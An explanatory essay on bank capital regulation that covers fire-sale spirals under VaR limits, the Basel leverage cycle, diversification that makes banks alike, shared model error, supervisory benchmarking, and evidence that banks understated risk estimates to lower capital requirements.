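
Suppose a bank has assets of 100, all with a risk weight of 100%, and capital of 8, which is the minimum. If it loses 2, its assets fall to 98 and its capital falls to 6, which supports only 6 ÷ 0.08 = 75 of assets. To get back to 8%, the bank must sell 23 of assets and use the money to repay debt. It could raise 1.84 of new capital instead, but Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, note that most banks in distress sell assets.

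If only one bank in ten has made this loss, the other nine can buy what it sells with little change in price. Each would take on about 2.6 of extra assets and need about 0.2 of spare capital to hold them.

If all ten banks have made the loss, they must sell 230 in total, and none of them can buy. The buyers have to come from outside the banking system, and they will want a discount. In this example, the price falls by 1% for every 100 sold, after each round of sales.

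| Round | Each bank's assets | Capital | Must sell | Price fall that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 73.3 | 4.3 | 19.8 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 52.4 | 3.2 | 12.2 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 39.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 33.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.2% |

The selling stops when each bank has about 30 of assets and 2.4 of capital. By then, each bank has lost 2 from the original shock and another 3.6 from the banks' own sales.

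The outcome depends heavily on the assumed discount, which nobody knows in advance. If the price falls by 0.5% for every 100 sold, each bank ends with capital of about 4.7. If it falls by 2%, almost no capital is left after the second round.

The forced sales in the example don't depend on VaR or an internal model. With every risk weight at 100%, the rule is a leverage ratio of 8%. Such a ratio may not push banks into the same asset, as Romano argues, but it still gives them a common reason to sell. Under a VaR rule, the requirement would also rise with volatility. If it rose from 8% to 10% after the shock, each bank could keep only 60 of assets and would have to sell 38 in the first round.

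A supervisor can interrupt the spiral by relaxing the rule. According to Daníelsson and Shin, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 British regulators suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Daníelsson and colleagues wanted Basel II to give supervisors this kind of discretion, and complained that the strict capital ratios in US statute ruled it out. Although they objected to common risk models, they wanted common enforcement. They feared that national supervisors would use discretion to favour their own banks, and asked for a mechanism to make supervisors apply it uniformly.

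### How a VaR limit can remove the buyers

The ten banks in the example are identical, so it's no surprise that they act alike. Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, studied what happens when traders differ. They simulated a market in which prices adjust until supply equals demand, once with a VaR limit on the traders and once without. An early version of this work supported the claim about crashes in the 2001 response, which describes how the model works:

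- Traders differ in how much risk they are willing to bear. Without a limit, a fall in prices leads cautious traders to sell and bolder ones to buy at what they see as a bargain.
- A VaR limit binds the bold traders most, because they hold the most risk. It makes them behave more like the cautious ones.
- When prices fall, the cautious traders still sell, but the bold traders have no room under their limits to buy. Prices must fall further before anyone takes the other side.
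- After a large enough shock, there may be no buyers left, and the market breaks down. Without the limit it would have kept working.

In Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand's simulations, prices were lower on average with the limit, volatility was higher, and liquidity was lower, meaning that it was harder to sell without moving the price. All these effects were especially strong in a crisis. An earlier version of the paper, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, reports deeper and longer slumps in prices. *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* also reports that widespread use of VaR raised volatility, in a different kind of simulation. Some of its traders follow price trends, others follow an asset's underlying value, and all must cut their positions when their VaR exceeds a threshold.

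Credit can disappear in the same way. Poledna, Thurner and colleagues (2013), in *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies*, study investors who buy with money borrowed from banks. When volatility is very low, a Basel II-style rule lets them borrow heavily. When volatility rises, the rule makes the most indebted investors sell and cuts borrowing by the investors who would otherwise have bought.

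This improves on the simple spiral by explaining how a common rule could make different firms act alike. But the comparison with a market that has no limits favours the unregulated market, because a bold trader who buys as prices fall helps everyone else only until he runs out of capital. The reported results cover prices, liquidity and volatility, not bank failures. A market without VaR was also not a realistic alternative in 1996, when banks had their own models and were asking the Committee to accept them. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the widespread use of VaR than about the effect of writing it into the Basel rules.

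### The Basel leverage cycle

In the models described so far, the selling starts only after an outside shock, but Aymanns and colleagues built a model in which it can start without one. They define leverage as assets divided by capital, the inverse of the leverage ratio, so a bank with leverage of 20 has a leverage ratio of 5%.

Their market contains one risky asset and two investors. A fund that does not borrow buys the asset when its price is below a fixed fundamental value and sells when it is above. A bank borrows as much as its risk limit allows. It estimates volatility from past prices, with a memory of about two years, and sets its leverage by the formula:

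target leverage = α × (σ² + σ₀²)^b

Here σ is the bank's estimate of volatility, α is its appetite for risk, and σ₀ is a small constant that keeps the target finite as volatility approaches zero. The exponent b determines how the bank responds to risk. At b = −0.5, leverage is inversely proportional to volatility, as under a VaR limit, so the bank doubles its leverage when its estimate of volatility halves. At b = 0, leverage is constant. When b is above zero, the bank borrows more when markets are more volatile.

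With b = −0.5, the model produces slow booms and sudden crashes. After a crash, the bank's estimate of volatility is high and its leverage is low. As the crash recedes into the past, the estimate falls, so the bank borrows and buys. The price rises steadily, which lowers the estimate further, so the bank borrows more. Eventually leverage is so high that a tiny increase in measured risk forces large sales. With the default α = 0.075, a rise in volatility from 1% to 1.5% cuts target leverage by a third, while a rise from 5% to 5.5% cuts it by only 9%. The bank's sales push the price down, volatility jumps and the bank must sell again, until the fund has bought enough to stop the fall. The cycle takes about 15 years without random shocks and about ten with them.

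Aymanns and colleagues then looked for the value of b that minimised the bank's average large loss while holding its average leverage at 5.8.

| Bank's size relative to the fund | Outside volatility | Best value of b | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Strong | −0.5 | VaR limit, as under Basel II |
| 10% | Weaker | About −0.2 | Mild response to volatility |
| 27% | Weaker | About 0 | Constant leverage |

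The conditions in the top row differ in two ways from those below it, so only the comparison between 10% and 27% isolates the effect of size. Still, the pattern supports the critics' central point that a VaR limit is the best policy for a bank too small to affect prices, but not when the investors who follow it make up a large part of the market. A regulator who tests the rule on one bank at a time would miss this change.

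A policy of sharply raising the bank's leverage in volatile markets also fails. The bank's purchases push up both prices and volatility, and in most high-leverage cases the model has no stable cycle, with the price going to zero or infinity instead. Using an earlier version of the model, Aymanns and Farmer had reported in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014) that such policies helped only under certain conditions, while a fixed cap on leverage curbed the cycle if regulators set it low enough. The 2015 paper adds a simpler remedy, which is to give banks more time to return to their targets. This greatly increased the leverage the market could bear before cycles began.

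Aymanns and colleagues suggest that risk management in the style of Basel II might have caused both the long calm before 2007 and the crash that followed, with the housing collapse only triggering the crash. They stress that they can't prove it. They chose the bank's risk appetite and size so that prices would roughly halve in a crash and the cycle would last about ten years, so the model's resemblance to the real boom and crash is partly built in. To get that resemblance, they had to accept leverage of about 6, when real banks typically had about 20. They compare the model with data from US broker-dealers, over which the Basel Committee had no authority. Basel II had barely taken effect before the crash, so any real cycle must have come from the 1996 amendment or from the firms' own risk limits. Aymanns and colleagues accept the second possibility, noting that prudent managers can create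 the cycle without any regulation.

Another limit is that the model uses a single bank to represent every investor with a leverage target. This assumes that they all move together, so we cannot use the model to test whether a common rule makes them do so.

### Diversification that makes banks alike

Banks that hold the same assets can fail together even if none of them sells in a hurry. Regulators usually encourage a bank to spread its loans across industries, so that losses in one industry are less likely to make it fail. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that spreading loans this way makes each bank less likely to fail but a systemic crisis more likely.

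In a simple example, two banks each have assets of 100 and capital of 8, and can lend to farms or to shipping companies. In any year, each kind of loan has a 9% chance of losing 12% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 20%, and losses on the two kinds are independent. A bank that lends only to farms fails if farm loans suffer either loss. A bank that splits its lending equally loses 6 and survives if only one kind of loan loses 12%, but it loses 10 and fails if one kind loses 20%.

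| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One lends to farms, the other to shipping | 10% | 1% |
| Both split equally between farms and shipping | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Each splits between two industries, with none in common | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Both lend only to farms | 10% | 10% |

When both banks diversify in the same way, each is much safer, but the chance that both fail nearly triples. On these numbers, specialised banks are better for society only if losing both does more than ten times as much damage as losing one. That condition is harder to meet for two banks than for a whole banking system. Wagner concludes that full diversification is no longer desirable when crises do such extra damage.

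Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, study the resulting conflict. Each bank wants the mix of assets that makes it safest, while a regulator who worries most about many failures at once wants the banks to differ. The dilemma is less severe if banks can diversify in different ways, as they do in the third row of the table. In practice, it is hard to find enough independent industries, especially in a recession that hits all of them.

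The IRB formula treats each loan separately and did little to reward diversification, so the Basel rules did not create this dilemma. A low risk weight on one class of asset pushes banks towards the last row of the table, where they are both alike and undiversified. Both banks benefit if the favoured asset is as safe as its weight implies, but they fail together if it isn't.

Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, point out that banks can also be alike in how they borrow. If all of them depend on short-term loans from financial markets, trouble in those markets threatens them all, whatever they own. Goodhart and Wagner add that extending bank-style regulation to insurers and investment banks can make more firms reach their limits at the same time.

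### Ten models or one

Shared errors in risk models can make firms fail together even without forced sales or identical portfolios. Suppose each of ten firms has a risk model with a 5% chance of missing some danger, and a firm fails if its model misses it.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one firm fails | 40% | 5% |
| All ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
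| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Diversity doesn't change the average number of failures, so it doesn't make the typical firm any safer. It replaces a small chance of many firms failing together with a large chance of isolated failures. If ten failures do exactly ten times the harm of one, neither arrangement is better for society.

There are good reasons to think that the harm from bank failures grows faster than their number. When one bank fails, others can buy its assets and take on its customers, but nobody can do that when ten fail. If the harm rises with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one, the shared model causes about seven times as much harm on average. If a single failure already does all the damage, only the top row counts, and the shared model is instead eight times safer.

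One objection to model diversity is that the extra models may be worse. A regulator who insists on the best available model will at least protect each firm, while ten firms that each build their own may include several that build badly. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, any loss of accuracy makes diversity a mistake. If harm rises with the square of that number, the ten separate models could each be wrong up to about 19% of the time before the shared model, which is wrong 5% of the time, became preferable. How much accuracy is worth giving up therefore depends on how much worse joint failure is, and no one has a precise figure for that.

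Independent models are harder to achieve than the example suggests, because VaR models with different equations are still estimated from the same recent prices. Daníelsson and colleagues observed that in practice banks used no more than the Committee's minimum of one year of data, although longer periods, such as ten years, gave better forecasts in the researchers' tests.

Bronk and Jacoby (2016), in *Uncertainty and the Dangers of Monocultures in Regulation, Analysis, and Practice*, argue for diversity because regulators face dangers with no known probability, so they cannot tell beforehand which practice will turn out best. The arithmetic leaves this out, because in the example everyone knows that each model is wrong 5% of the time. Common rules also shape what specialists look for, so specialists share blind spots. If countries keep different rules, they can compare results and copy the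 rules that work better. Bronk and Jacoby draw mainly on philosophy, biology and the history of ideas, and they concede that their examples are not decisive evidence. They also accept that common rules cut costs and stop countries from undercutting one another. They want governments to recognise each other's rules and coordinate, rather than each acting alone.

### Insurers with one to four risk models

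Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) test shared error in more detail in *A simulation of the insurance industry*. They study catastrophe insurers, which need models of hurricanes and earthquakes and mostly rent them from a few suppliers. Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules since 2016, requires risk models to be certified, which has encouraged firms to buy them ready-made. In a survey of insurers in Bermuda, the share that relied on a single supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share that used all three main suppliers fell from 21% to zero.

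The simulated industry insures 20,000 properties in four regions. Catastrophes strike at random, and most are moderate but a few are enormous. Each insurer uses one risk model to decide how many policies its capital can support, and normally holds capital of at least twice the model's VaR. Every model underestimates the danger in one region and overestimates it in the other three. The four models are equally accurate overall and differ only in which region's danger they underestimate.

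Heinrich and colleagues ran the simulation 400 times in each of four settings, with all firms using the same risk model or divided among two, three or four models. Each run covered 4,000 months, of which they discarded the first 1,200. They used the same sequences of catastrophes in all four settings, so differences in luck could not explain the results. They also repeated the simulations without reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, and with a safety margin of one times VaR instead of two.

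| Models in use | Standard case | No reinsurers | Lower safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

The figures are counts of events in which more than 10% of all firms failed, though Heinrich and colleagues mistakenly describe them in one passage as numbers of firms. Moving from one model to four cut these events by 63% in the standard case, but the total number of bankruptcy events of all sizes hardly changed. As in the ten-firm example, diversity mainly turned large failures into smaller ones.

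It also had benefits that the simple example doesn't predict. The average number of active insurers rose from 52 to about 68, and insurers had about one and a half times as much capital free for new business. With one model, about 50% more properties were uninsured, mainly because firms that shared a view of the risks found it harder to build balanced portfolios.

The same table shows that a larger safety margin reduced large events more than a greater variety of models did. With one model, raising the margin from one to two times VaR cut large events by 81%. Keeping the lower margin and moving from one model to four cut them by 54%. Making both changes cut them by 93%. A regulator who cannot get firms to use different models can therefore still greatly reduce large events by requiring more capital, though the table leaves out the costs of capital.

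Heinrich and colleagues describe their industry as entirely hypothetical and did not fit it to data from real insurers. They gave the risk models equal accuracy and made sure no two were wrong about the same region, so the direction of the result follows almost directly from the set-up. Real suppliers of risk models use much the same historical records and would probably share some mistakes, which would shrink the benefit of diversity. The simulation adds to the arithmetic by showing that this benefit survives when firms go bankrupt, new ones enter, prices adjust and reinsurers spread the losses. The insurer MS Amlin funded the research.

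The interests of a single insurer also conflict with those of the industry. Heinrich and colleagues note that a firm usually gets better forecasts by averaging several models. If every firm averaged the same four models, each would be more accurate, but they would all be identical again. Wagner describes the same problem with diversified loans.

### Would banks herd without a common rule?

Even if all of these arguments are right about the danger of similar banks, they could be wrong about the rules, because banks may have become similar for other reasons, as Romano concedes. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, whom Goodhart and Wagner cite, attribute part of the herding to bailouts, because banks that expect a rescue only if many fail at once have an incentive to take the same risks as their rivals.

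The farm and shipping loans show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the government rescues the owners only if both banks fail. A bank has a 10% chance of failing each year whether it lends to farms or to shipping. If it lends to shipping while its rival lends to farms, it fails alone in 9% of years, and its owners lose everything. If both banks lend to farms, they only fail together, so the government always rescues the owners. The owners therefore gain from imitation, even though it makes the banking system far more fragile. This incentive exists even without risk weights.

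Goodhart and Wagner add that banks insure one another too heavily because they ignore the cost of a general crisis. In August 2007, a group of hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily when one fund's sales lowered the prices of assets the others held. Both that episode and the crash of 1987 closely match the selling spiral, but bank capital rules don't explain either of them.

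The objection seriously weakens the claim that harmonisation *created* the similarity. Supporting that claim would require comparing banks under the common rule with similar banks outside it, and none of the simulations does so. The objection does less to weaken the case for changing the rules, because if banks are inclined to herd anyway, a regulator has more reason to avoid pushing them further in the same direction.

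Goodhart and Wagner go further and propose that a bank hold more capital if its profits or share price move closely with the rest of the sector, and less if they do not. Banks could then choose the cheapest way to differ, and regulators would not have to decide who should lend to whom. Since share prices tend to move together in a crisis, the requirement would depend on a bank's rank among its peers rather than on its correlation with the sector. This avoids raising every bank's requirement during a crisis, but the requirement would also stay the same if all banks grew more alike at the same pace.

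## Tests of banks' internal models on the same loans and portfolios

If banks' models share an error, many banks should underestimate the same risk. Since 2012 supervisors have regularly given groups of banks identical portfolios and compared their risk estimates. These differ a great deal, so the rules did not make every bank's model the same. But estimates can differ widely and still all be too low. Researchers can detect that only by comparing the estimates with the defaults and trading losses that followed.

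### One trading portfolio, seventeen answers

In the Basel Committee's first exercise, in 2012, fifteen international banks calculated the risk of 26 hypothetical trading portfolios, made up mostly of simple positions in shares, currencies, commodities, interest rates and credit. All the banks used the same positions, so differences in their own holdings could not affect the results. According to the Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), about a quarter of the variation in the capital requirement for a diversified portfolio came from the different multipliers that supervisors had set for the banks. The minimum was still three, as in the 1996 amendment, but some banks had multipliers as high as 5.5.

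The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) covers the second exercise, which followed in June 2013. Seventeen banks from nine countries assessed 35 portfolios, this time including complex products. Besides VaR, they calculated two measures the Committee had added after the crisis. Stressed VaR uses prices from a period of market turmoil instead of the recent past, and the incremental risk charge covers defaults and rating downgrades. An international team of supervisors then visited six of the banks to ask how their models worked.

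The largest of the 35 combined the positions from the others:

| Capital required for the largest portfolio | With each bank's actual multipliers | With multipliers of three for every bank |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €6.3 million | €6.3 million |
| Median | €15.3 million | €14.2 million |
| Highest | €19.7 million | €19.7 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 26% | 30% |

One bank needed three times as much capital as another for identical positions, and differences in supervisors' multipliers did not explain the gap. Setting every multiplier to three slightly widened the relative spread in capital requirements, whereas in the first exercise the same change had narrowed it from 31% to 23%. Supervisors' multipliers had become more similar since then, and by 2013 no bank's multiplier for VaR was above 4.2. Nearly all the remaining variation came from choices that the rules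 left to banks.

For VaR, the most important choices were the length of the data period and the way a bank combined general market risk with the risks of particular issuers. The Basel Committee also recalculated each bank's VaR using the same data period, the same conversion from one-day to ten-day VaR and the same method of finding the 99% level. This removed about a third of the variation between banks. The rest came from the banks' different estimates of how much the same positions would have gained or lost on past days.

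The banks' models also differed in how far a gain on one position would offset a loss on another. In the VaR models, this diversification benefit reduced the risk of the largest portfolio by as little as 60% at one bank and as much as 87% at another. If the risks of the separate positions added up to €100 million, the first bank would report €40 million and the second €13 million.

Ten of the banks also assessed seven portfolios of hedged securitisation positions, a business that most of them were winding down. Their results differed even more on these portfolios. The widest spread was in a measure used to set a minimum requirement, which was meant to keep the modelled figure from falling too low. Banks calculated this measure from their own estimates of PD and LGD, so the minimum also depended partly on their models.

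The Basel Committee warned that such exercises show potential differences, not the actual differences in banks' real portfolios. The models also date from 2012 and 2013. But banks have been free to choose a data period and a statistical method since 1996, and Daníelsson had found fivefold gaps between common VaR methods before Basel II. Banks' trading models were therefore probably not much more alike in 2007.

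The Committee wrote that if all banks modelled in the same way, "they could create additional financial instability", so it did not regard all of this variation as a fault. But it also thought that large differences undermined trust in capital ratios and distorted competition. It did not say how much variation was acceptable, and its main proposals were to narrow banks' modelling choices and make supervisors more consistent.

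### Banks that rank borrowers alike

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 large banks' estimates of the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks differed on the level of risk but ranked the borrowers in much the same order, which matters more for herding. For example, one bank might give three companies default probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, while another gave them 0.2%, 1% and 4%.

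Differences of this kind could move an outlying bank's capital ratio from 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%, though most banks were closer together. Estimates were most alike for companies and least alike for governments, perhaps because governments default so rarely that banks have little data.

The banks may have agreed on the ranking because they were good at judging borrowers. But their agreement also means that a formula based on their estimates favours the same borrowers at every bank, even if some banks' estimates are higher overall than others'. If all 32 banks wrongly rank one kind of borrower among the safest, they all have a reason to lend to it, and this shared error will look like consistency in a test that compares the banks only with one another.

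The Basel Committee also studied supervisory data from more than 100 major banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in the assets they held. Banks still had quite different mixes of assets in 2013, which is some evidence that common rules had not given them all the same balance sheet.

### Convergence in Europe

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, now runs these comparisons every year. For the EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), 43 banks from 13 countries took part, which was every EU banking group with an approved internal model for market risk. The EBA measures disagreement by interquartile dispersion:

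dispersion = (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

A quarter of the banks report figures below Q1, and three quarters report figures below Q3. A dispersion of 14% means that the bank at Q3 reports about a third more risk than the bank at Q1.

| Measure | Average dispersion, 2020 | Average dispersion, 2025 | Q3 relative to Q1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 18% | 14% | 1.3 times |
| Stressed VaR | 29% | 27% | 1.7 times |
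| Incremental risk charge | 49% | 43% | 2.5 times |

The dispersion in an approximate capital requirement based on VaR and stressed VaR was 21% in 2025. It was 19% with a common multiplier of three, so differences in supervisors' multipliers again accounted for little of the dispersion.

The VaR figures have converged unevenly. Their dispersion reached 27% in 2021, then fell to 14% in 2024 and stayed there. The long-term decline is clearest for currency portfolios, where dispersion fell from 41% in 2017 to 11% in 2025. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the tests themselves. In 2024, banks' figures for the current market value of the currency positions had a dispersion of 19%, though market value should involve little judgement. That dispersion fell to 3% after the EBA clarified how to record forward contracts.

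Stressed VaR differs more between banks, partly because they choose their own stress period. When the EBA compared only banks that used 2008–09, the figures were closer. Using the same period makes banks easier to compare, but it also means they are all preparing for a repeat of the same crisis. A prescribed method can make results even more uniform. The EBA (2026) reported an average dispersion of only 8% for the main part of the new standardised approach to market risk.

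Estimates of default risk have also become more alike. In the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), the interval that contained nearly all banks' average PDs for companies shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The spread among the middle half of banks hardly changed, so the convergence came from banks with more extreme estimates. LGD estimates showed no such clear trend. These figures come from banks' real portfolios, so some of the differences reflect different borrowers. But when the EBA grouped banks by their default rates over ten years, PDs within each group still varied more than the borrowers' records seemed to justify.

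The EBA suggests that supervisors' efforts to standardise modelling may have caused the narrowing. Whether this made the system safer depends on which banks changed their estimates. A bank whose estimates are far below its peers' is dangerous if its borrowers are no safer, and correcting those estimates reduces the risk of failure without any obvious harm to the system. Getting a cautious bank to lower its estimates would remove a useful difference between banks. EU law requires supervisors to act against unjustified underestimates without causing herd behaviour. In the 2025 exercise, supervisors judged 10–13% of estimates in several portfolios to be too low without good reason, but rarely more than 5% to be too high.

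### Why different estimates can share an error

A simple equation explains why these comparisons can miss a shared error:

estimate = true risk × common error × the bank's own error

Suppose three banks hold the same portfolio and its true risk is €20 million. Their individual errors multiply their estimates by 0.8, 1 and 1.4. Their common error multiplies all three estimates by 1 if their data are representative, but by 0.5 if they all use data from a calm period in which prices moved half as much as normal.

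| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | Dispersion, using A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from representative data | €16 million | €20 million | €28 million | 27% |
| Estimate from calm data | €8 million | €10 million | €14 million | 27% |

Using data from a calm period halves every estimate but leaves the dispersion unchanged, because the common error cancels out of the formula. If each bank holds capital equal to its estimate, a loss of €18 million at each bank wipes out only Bank A in the first case but all three in the second. An exercise that compares the banks with one another would give supervisors the same result in both cases. In the second case, it may also make Bank C look too cautious, although its estimate is the least wrong.

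The Basel Committee's figures show that diversity among banks' models helps with medium-sized losses but not with large ones. A loss of €10 million on the largest portfolio would have exceeded the requirements of fewer than half the 17 banks, but a loss of €20 million would have exceeded the requirements of all 17.

Banks' models can share an error because of the one-year data period for VaR or the fixed mortgage correlation in the IRB formula. They can also share one because every bank has an incentive to report less risk, which could reduce its required capital. Even banks with completely different data and models can each settle doubtful points in the way that lowers required capital. If a downturn leaves many banks short of capital, this incentive grows stronger at all of them at once.

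### The same German firm under two approaches

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and its largest banks moved to the IRB approach one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to trust each model before approving it. For several years, the banks therefore estimated PDs both for loans where the estimate determined required capital and for loans where it did not. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this difference to test whether the capital rule affected the estimates. They had records of individual loans up to 2012 from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

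Behn and colleagues' main test compares estimates for the same firm in the same year from two banks, one that has already moved the relevant portfolio to the IRB approach and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the firm's probability of default (PD) within a year, but only the first can reduce its capital requirement by choosing a low figure. PDs were 22–29% lower where they determined capital. At the median PD of 0.38%, this reduced the capital needed for the loan by about 12.5–17.5%. Because the firm and year are the same, the recession and differences between borrowers can't easily explain the gap. It remained when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

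Behn and colleagues also found that PDs for loans under the IRB approach were well below actual default rates, while PDs for loans not yet moved to that approach did not have the same bias. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If banks had used actual default rates instead of their PDs, their required capital for IRB loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

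That last figure is a rough calculation, and one objection to it is that a PD should reflect an average year, while the sample covers a severe recession. But the shortfall appeared in every year up to 2012, including the recovery, and the recession can't explain why banks gave the same firm a lower PD when their capital requirement depended on it.

The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than their PDs implied, because they charged higher interest on loans in the IRB portfolios. The shortfall was also larger where a bank had more to gain from a low estimate:

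- It was largest for firms with low PDs, where a small reduction in the PD saves the most capital.
- For the same firm in the same year, banks short of capital reported lower PDs, as did banks for which lending was a large part of the business.
- It was more pronounced under the advanced IRB approach, which left more of the inputs to the bank, than under the foundation approach.

Deliberate falsification is only one possible explanation for the low PDs. When an existing loan moved to the IRB approach, its PD did not change significantly, so banks did not simply mark down their old estimates. PDs fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable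 once people have a reason to influence it. Bankers may have left out unfavourable information about a borrower that no supervisor could check, such as an impression from a meeting.

The reform also led the banks that used it to increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standardised approach. The growth was strongest for firms with low PDs, as the Basel Committee had intended, but these were the firms whose risk the banks underestimated most. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, Haselmann and Vig conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence of bias, because the study does not measure whether better-targeted lending outweighed the harm, and a flat charge also distorts lending, as it did under Basel I.

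The most important result for the question of shared error is that German banks' risk estimates were all biased downward once lower estimates reduced the capital they had to hold. The estimates could have differed widely, because many of the banks had more than 100 separate risk models with thousands of parameters. The test begins with the introduction of Basel II in 2007, so it can't show that biased credit estimates weakened banks before the crisis.

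### Other evidence of bias, and the banks' reply

Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a similar pattern in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than other lenders in the same syndicate, and their risk estimates explained less of the interest rates they charged. This comparison is even closer to a controlled test than the German one because the banks are assessing the same loan. It can show which banks' estimates are low relative to others, but not whether all the estimates are too low.

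In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng counted the days on which a bank's trading losses exceeded its reported VaR. They found that these breaches became substantially more frequent in the quarter after the bank's capital fell. Under the backtesting rules, a bank with few breaches so far in the year can have some more before its multiplier rises, so it risks little by reporting a low VaR. The link between low capital and breaches supported the idea that banks responded to this incentive. The researchers also found that under-reporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when a shared error does most harm.

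The banking lobby has replied that average risk weights rose after banks adopted the IRB approach, which suggests that banks were not generally trying to lower them. The rise would be good evidence of this if borrowers' true risk had stayed the same, but if borrowers became riskier, average risk weights could rise even as banks understated risk more. Suppose a recession raises the default rate among a bank's borrowers from 1% to 2%, and the bank raises its PD from 0.8% to 1.2%. Its average risk weight rises, but its PD goes from 80% of the default rate to only 60%. Comparing two banks' PDs for the same firm avoids this problem because the firm's true risk is the same at both.

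More recent European data are more favourable to the banks. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, compared estimated probabilities of default (PDs) with actual defaults on loans to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. The average PD was about 1.5 times the default rate and exceeded it every year. If European banks' estimates for these loans still shared a bias, it was now towards caution.

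Banks differed widely around this average. About a tenth of them had PDs no higher than half their default rates, while another tenth had PDs at least seven times their default rates. One bank's excess caution does not cover another's losses, so Casellina and colleagues, who work at the EBA, also tested each rating grade at each bank. They began with a standard test that treats defaults as independent. In a grade of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1%, a bank should expect ten defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the chance of 16 or more defaults would be less than 5%, so the test would count 16 defaults as a sign that the PD was too low.

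Borrowers do not default independently, however, because a recession hits many of them at once. With the Basel correlation for mortgages, 0.15, the same grade would have 16 or more defaults in nearly one year in five, even if its PD were exactly right. The standard test therefore accuses too many models. Casellina and colleagues corrected for this and for the tendency of one bad year to follow another:

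| Test | Share of exposures with a PD that was too low | Effect of raising those PDs on banks' overall Tier 1 capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults treated as independent | 16.7% | Falls by about 0.10 percentage points |
| Corrected for correlation | About 3% | Falls by about 0.04 percentage points |

Tier 1 capital is the higher-quality part of a bank's capital, mainly shareholders' money. Even the larger effect would reduce a 15% ratio only to 14.9%.

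The correction is fair to each bank, but it makes a shared error harder to find. If all banks set their PDs too low, all will have more defaults than expected in a bad year, and the corrected test will attribute much of the excess to the bad year. Distinguishing PDs that are too low from the effect of a bad year would take many more years of data. The period from 2017 to 2024 is also a weak test because it contains no banking crisis like that of 2008.

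The contrast with Germany may also reflect better rules. Supervisors had made banks add margins for uncertainty to their PDs, and the EBA's credit-risk exercise suggests that these margins and the regulatory minimums raise PDs. The PDs that banks estimate for their accounts, which lack the same margins and minimums, were usually lower than those they used for capital. For mortgages, the typical accounting PD was 63% of the capital PD. But the gap between capital PDs and default rates may be shrinking in some retail portfolios, where default rates have risen more than PDs since 2022. PDs used for capital are long-run averages, so they respond slowly to rising defaults at every bank that calculates them this way.

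### VaR breaches in 2007 and 2008

Trading models offer a more direct test of what happened in the crisis, because banks had used them to set capital for about ten years before it began. If ten banks have accurate models and independent losses, two or more should lose more than their models' 99% thresholds on the same day only about once a year, and five or more almost never.

Simultaneous breaches are not enough to establish a shared error. Ten banks with identical portfolios and perfect models would also breach together, because they would lose money on the same days. The number of breaches helps to separate the explanations, because an accurate model has only two or three a year:

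| Breaches at each bank in a year | Timing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | Different days | Accurate models, different portfolios |
| Two or three | Same days | Accurate models, shared exposure |
| Many, at a few banks | Any | Errors at those banks |
| Many, at most banks | Same weeks or months | Shared error, often with shared exposure |

The Federal Reserve economists James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń examined the VaR figures of several large US banks before and during the crisis. Before the crisis, the figures were highly conservative and losses rarely exceeded them. During the crisis, losses exceeded them far too often, and these breaches came in clusters. A supervisor who counted breaches in the calm years would have seen banks in the green zone and had no reason to intervene.

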